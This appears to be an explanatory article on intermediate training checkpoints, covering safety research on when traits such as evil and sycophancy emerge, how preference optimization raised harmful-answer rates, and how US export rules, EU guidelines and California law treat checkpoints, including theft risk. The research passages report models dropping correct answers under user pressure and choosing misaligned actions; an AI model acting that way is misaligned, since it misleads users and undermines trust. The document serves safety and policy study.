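Safety researchers use intermediate checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a harmful trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) does this for evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), rudeness and humour, using 17 published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B.

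At each checkpoint, the model continued short texts about a character who had the trait or its opposite. The team recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing, and calculated a persona vector:

v = average activation when the trait appears − average activation when its opposite appears

If adding the vector v to the activations makes the trait stronger in new text, the model represents the trait along that direction. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, but they still influenced the finished chat model.

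The team repeated the study on Apertus 8B with broadly similar results. They couldn't confirm how early the vectors form, though, because the earliest published Apertus checkpoint comes 1.4% into the run. Vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens also had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that developers should intervene early in pretraining, but they didn't test doing so. A vector for evil also doesn't make a model malicious, since any model needs some representation of a villain to write a convincing one.

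Other traits appear later. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already gave weight to false claims in the prompt, but the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent until post-training. A developer would have to address these two forms of sycophancy at different stages.

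Post-training can also make a model less safe partway through. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that a group of role-play prompts drew harmful answers from OLMo 3 7B 39.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 70.0% of the time after preference optimization. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* likewise found that preference optimization raised the share of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think versions. Without a checkpoint from each stage, outsiders would have seen only the final rate.

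Published checkpoints also reduce the compute needed to test remedies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cost and slow feedback among the main obstacles to experiments with pretraining data. Each full run in the study by Tice's team took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. For its unfiltered baseline, the team ran only mid-training, starting from the published Deep Ignorance checkpoint. Kyle O'Brien is an author on both projects, but anyone can download the same files.

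Tice and colleagues then gave all their models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Since most of the benefit came from mid-training alone, an outsider who finishes someone else's pre-anneal checkpoint could add this safeguard in the same run.

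## How rules on model weights treat checkpoints

Governments often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers. This test is harder to apply to a run with many saved checkpoints than to a single finished model. A regulator has to decide whether "weights" includes the earlier checkpoints, whether a model's compute includes compute someone else used to train it, and who must comply after an outsider extends the run.

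The most detailed answers are in a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the rule in January 2025. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a new classification for model weights, 4E091.

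### The control on closed weights

Under 4E091, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model out of the United States if training had used 10²⁶ operations or more. By the usual formula, Trinity Large's whole pretraining run comes to 1.3% of that. The rule exempted many transfers to companies from 18 partner countries. For most other destinations, officials would presume that they should refuse a licence.

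The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for controlling the weights. Anyone who has them can copy them, send them anywhere, and more easily remove the developer's safeguards. Someone who has only the architecture and code still needs thousands of advanced chips to train new weights. The agency chose compute as a rough measure of a model's ability, partly because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before they start training.

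### Which files count

The entry covers "parameters", which it also calls model weights and defines as "any value learned during training", such as weights and biases. An intermediate checkpoint consists of such values, so one saved after the run has passed 10²⁶ operations clearly falls under the entry.

A checkpoint saved earlier in the same run is harder to classify. It could count as a separate model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would need no licence. But the entry covers parameters "for" a model trained with that many, and the final model also learned the earlier values during its training. On that reading, every checkpoint from the run becomes controlled once the run reaches the threshold, including copies the developer has already sent abroad. The first reading seems more workable because a retroactive control would be hard to apply, but the text doesn't settle which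 reading is correct.

The entry mentions checkpoints only in a note on synthetic data, where it treats "different checkpoints" as variants of the same model. This suggests that the drafters knew about checkpoints and thought of them as belonging together, but the note's definition applies only to models that generate training data.

The entry doesn't mention optimizer states. The software computes AdamW's averages m and v during training, but an engineer wouldn't normally call them learned, and the reference to "model weights" also suggests that the entry doesn't cover them. This would rarely matter in practice, because a full training checkpoint also contains the weights and a company would need a licence for it anyway. Only a separate file containing just m and v could fall outside the control, and nobody can run a model with that file alone.

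### Counting the operations

The definition of "operations" includes pretraining and any later training, such as fine-tuning, regardless of who did each part. A company that extended someone else's checkpoint would therefore have to count the compute used to train that checkpoint as well as its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates how to count operations using a single layer with N weights. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass, so D pieces take 6ND, the formula used throughout for training compute. But the rule requires developers to count all relevant operations, including the attention operations that 6ND omits, so a developer just under the threshold by the simple formula could be over it by the full count.

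Collecting and selecting training text doesn't count toward the total, but generating it with another model can. If more than 10% of the training operations use unpublished text from a single model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that text. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train that model count too.

The eight trillion synthetic tokens made for the Trinity models show how much this could add. If one model with ten billion active parameters had generated them all, at about two operations per parameter per token, it would have taken 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or 12% of Trinity Large's pretraining compute.

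Without the note about checkpoints, a developer could generate 9% of the text with one checkpoint and 9% with the next, and count neither. The rule is more lenient for a published generator, because the operations used to train it never count.

The rule counts no operation more than once. In its example, model A helps train models B and C, which both help train D, and A's training counts once toward D's total. The entry doesn't cover averaged weights, but the same principle would be a sensible way to count them. For a model like OLMo 2 7B, which AI2 averaged from three anneals of the same checkpoint, the developer would count the shared pretraining once and add all three anneals.

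### Published weights and closed derivatives

The entry doesn't control published parameters, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This exemption applies only to the published values, so if a developer publishes an intermediate checkpoint but withholds the finished weights, the exemption doesn't cover the finished weights.

A gated download is less certain to qualify as published. US export regulations generally treat material as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A checkpoint behind a login and an acceptable-use policy, as the Apertus checkpoints are, might fail that test if the terms limit redistribution. The Apertus models were far too small for the export controls to apply to them anyway.

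A further clause also exempts closed models derived from published ones, unless the additional training operations exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ or are "more than 25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The percentage is ambiguous because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One is the technical note that defines operations, and the other separately excludes models less capable than the best published one. The clause also doesn't specify whether "the training operations" are those of the original model or of the new one.

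O is the number of operations in the original model, and A is the number added. If the quarter refers to the original model, the added training exceeds it when A > O/4. If it refers to the new model's total, the condition is A > (O + A)/4, or A > O/3. If it refers to the other note, the limit is a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, written here as C, and is the same for everyone.

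| Meaning of the 25% | Limit on A | Limit if O = 3 × 10²⁶ and C = 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the original model's training | O/4 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| A quarter of the new model's total | O/3 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| A quarter of what it takes to match the best published model | C/4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |

The highest limit in this example is twice the lowest. For smaller models the choice hardly matters, because the fixed figure is higher. That figure, 2.5 × 10²⁵, was probably chosen because it is a quarter of 10²⁶. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed figure would have been the limit in nearly every case at the time.

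The rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators abroad are clearer. According to AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), these operators could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model". That wording favours the first meaning, although one could argue that the drafters would have used the same words in both places if they had meant the same thing.

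The rule's introduction also gives a different fixed figure, 2 × 10²⁵. If a company extended a published model trained on 8 × 10²⁵ operations by 2.2 × 10²⁵ and kept the result closed, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁶, above the main threshold. The extended model would have needed a licence under the introduction's figure but not under the entry's. The entry is the text that amends the regulations, so its figure should prevail.

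The exclusion for less capable models means that the main threshold can change as stronger models are published. A closed model needs no licence if its training used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The reasoning is that nobody would steal weights when better ones are freely available. A developer who publishes a very strong checkpoint can therefore remove the licence requirement for other companies' closed models.

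Benchmarks are a poor way to apply this exclusion to a pre-anneal checkpoint. OLMo 2 7B's average score rose by about ten points in its short final training stage. An agency that tested only the checkpoint from before that stage would have set the threshold by the lower score, even though outsiders could reach roughly the higher score with a few percent more compute.

### In force but not enforced

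The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

A year after the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that one version of the press release had the department "announcing" a rescission and another had it "initiating" one. The department said the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress.

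The formal rescission came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the agency filed the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. The rule removes the 4E091 control, the related provision on weights produced abroad, and the approval scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). As of December 2026, therefore, a US company no longer needs a 4E091 licence to export closed weights, whether from the middle of a run or the end.

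The new rule is instead meant to limit who can use the chips. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents out large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Holland & Knight give the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

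AI2 used 512 H100s for each of its two mid-training runs of OLMo 3 32B. A single final stage like these would fit under the limit, but extending pretraining by several trillion tokens would take a very long time on so few chips. The new rule therefore affects some extensions of a published checkpoint, but only because of the compute they still need.

### Europe and California

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models. They treat a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run and including any further training by the same provider, so a provider that publishes a checkpoint every thousand steps still has one model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure. Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this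 threshold or learning that they will, so planned compute matters as well as compute already used.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Their duties then cover only the modification. If they can't find out how much compute the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. A third of the original compute is a quarter of the new total, so the European test matches one possible reading of the American clause.

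California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. This count includes the compute for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The law covers developers once they have begun training such a model, if they intend to use that much compute. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a university group that extended a very large checkpoint would be exempt from them.

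### Three cases

TrueBase, Arcee AI's published pre-anneal checkpoint, took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train. The table shows how the rules would apply to two ways of continuing its training, as if the export rule were still in force.

| | Anneal on 100 billion tokens | Extend by seven trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added operations | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Share of original compute | 1% | 70% |
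| Total | 7.9 × 10²³ | 1.33 × 10²⁴ |
| US export licence for the closed result | No | No |
| New provider under the European guidelines | No | Yes |
| Frontier model in California | No | No |

A company could finish TrueBase, keep the result closed and send it abroad without a licence, because the model would still have less than 1% of the compute that triggered the control. The derived-model clause does not apply at this scale. To reach 10²⁶ operations, the company would have to train the model on about 1,270 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as Arcee AI used for the whole run.

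Under the European test, an outsider who continues training TrueBase takes on a provider's duties for the new part if the added training uses more than a third of TrueBase's compute. That third is 2.6 × 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 trillion tokens at this model size. An outsider who only anneals the checkpoint doesn't take on these duties. But compute is a weak guide to who has shaped a finished model's behaviour, because the short final stage may change its benchmark scores and behaviour more than trillions of tokens of ordinary web text would.

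Neither case makes Arcee AI responsible for the exports of someone who extends its model. The US rule placed the duty on whoever sent the closed weights abroad. Cloud companies had a smaller role, which was to ask foreign customers who wanted to train a model above the threshold whether they planned to export it. A cloud company that didn't ask could have become an accomplice to a violation.

In the third case, which is hypothetical, a laboratory plans a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes a checkpoint at 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the US threshold. Staying below the threshold gives the laboratory no advantage under the export rule, because published checkpoints are exempt at any size. The finished weights still need a licence because the laboratory added 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations after the published checkpoint, well above the allowance for derived models.

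Publishing a later checkpoint would have changed the outcome. Suppose the laboratory releases the checkpoint at 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, just before annealing. The remaining 2 × 10²⁵ operations are below the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁵. If the checkpoint counts as a model of its own, the finished closed model is a lightly modified version of a published one, and the laboratory can export it without a licence. The clause does not require the second developer to be a different company. Few laboratories would have been tempted, because they would have had to publish the result of nine tenths of their training compute. But the exempt weights would include all the abilities added in mid-training and post-training.

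The threshold matters more if the laboratory shares the checkpoint privately. On the narrower reading of "parameters", it could send a foreign partner a checkpoint trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations without a licence, and the partner could finish the run. The rule guarded against this by covering weights produced abroad with advanced chips under US jurisdiction, and by barring approved data-centre operators from training a controlled model "in whole or in part" outside the partner countries without permission. The words "in part" apply on the basis of the planned total, so splitting the run into small segments wouldn't have avoided the restriction.

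In California, the laboratory in this example is a frontier developer from the start of the run because it intends to exceed the state's compute threshold, though the published checkpoint isn't a frontier model yet. Both the checkpoint and the finished model are far above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the laboratory should have notified the Commission long before publishing the checkpoint.

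### Stored checkpoints as targets for theft

Closed developers also keep intermediate checkpoints, and a thief could finish training a stolen one as easily as a published one. A long run leaves many checkpoints on disk, and a thief could take the weights from any of them without the bulky optimizer state.

The January 2025 rule, as reproduced in AGORA, set unusually specific storage requirements. They applied to approved data-centre operators abroad and to foreign facilities that received controlled weights under the exemption for companies from partner countries. The operator had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights. If the weights could leak out through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, carefully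 reviewed set of functions.

This standard is hard for a training run to meet. The 16-bit weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and an interface passing just 127 kilobytes per second would let all of them out in six months. Saving the full 14-terabyte training state in ten minutes takes 23 gigabytes per second, over 180,000 times that rate. The storage system of a large training cluster therefore could not meet the speed limit, and the operator would have had to rely on restricting what the interface can do. Shared research machines like the one used for Apertus would also fail the requirement for dedicated devices if they held controlled weights.

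The strictest of these conditions applied only to weights under 4E091. On the narrower reading, a checkpoint saved at half the compute threshold would have had weaker protection than one from the end of the same run. Because this was an export rule, it required nothing of an American developer that kept its checkpoints in the United States.

Other guidance covers saved copies more evenly. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them, so an old checkpoint forgotten on a backup disk still needs protection. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights are public,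 for much the same reason as the American rule did.

### Do published checkpoints weaken these controls?

One argument that published checkpoints weaken export controls is that whoever downloads one inherits the compute used to train it. Anyone who downloads TrueBase, for example, gets the benefit of more than half of Arcee AI's pretraining compute for free. Export controls on chips are meant to make training expensive for certain buyers, and every published checkpoint reduces what those buyers have to spend. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it counted inherited operations towards the threshold for closed models.

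A pre-anneal checkpoint may also be a better starting point than a finished model, as Wang and colleagues argue. That advantage would apply equally to anyone who wants to train the model on dangerous material. Such a checkpoint also lacks any safeguards the developer added later.

Publishing a checkpoint is also permanent. In explaining its control on closed weights, the agency warned that once diverted, weights would be hard to stop from spreading. The same is true of a checkpoint that its developer later regrets publishing. Better training methods or better public datasets could make an old checkpoint more useful than it was at release.

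The strongest objection is that people can already extend finished models, as Cursor and Thomson Reuters did. Tissue and colleagues' formula predicts almost the same loss on familiar text after a long extension, whether the starting checkpoint was annealed or not. The difference between the two could be larger on new text, but the evidence comes from small models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also argued in 2025 that open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". It expected small companies and independent safety researchers, among others, to benefit. That judgement could change as open models improve, and the agency promised to keep monitoring them. The judgement still fits the developers who publish the most about their training. Training Apertus 1.5 70B, the largest of the fully documented models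 discussed here, took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of the old export threshold.

The remaining objection, that anyone extending a run still needs compute and data, holds for long extensions such as repeating the rest of the Trinity run. The agency's latest chip rule targets purchases of computing power on that scale. But the objection is weak for a short final stage, which needs little compute and can use a public data mixture like AI2's. For dangerous subjects, suitable text may be harder to get than compute, as O'Brien and colleagues expect.

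How much a checkpoint adds therefore depends mainly on what else its developer has published. If the finished base model is already public, an earlier checkpoint saves little for someone extending the model, though it may be slightly easier to train on new text. If the developer keeps the finished model closed, a late checkpoint gives outsiders the result of most of the training compute and lets them complete the model cheaply. The 2025 rule would have allowed that release without a licence. None of the major closed developers' releases discussed here took this form, so the case for tighter rules rests on what developers could do in future.
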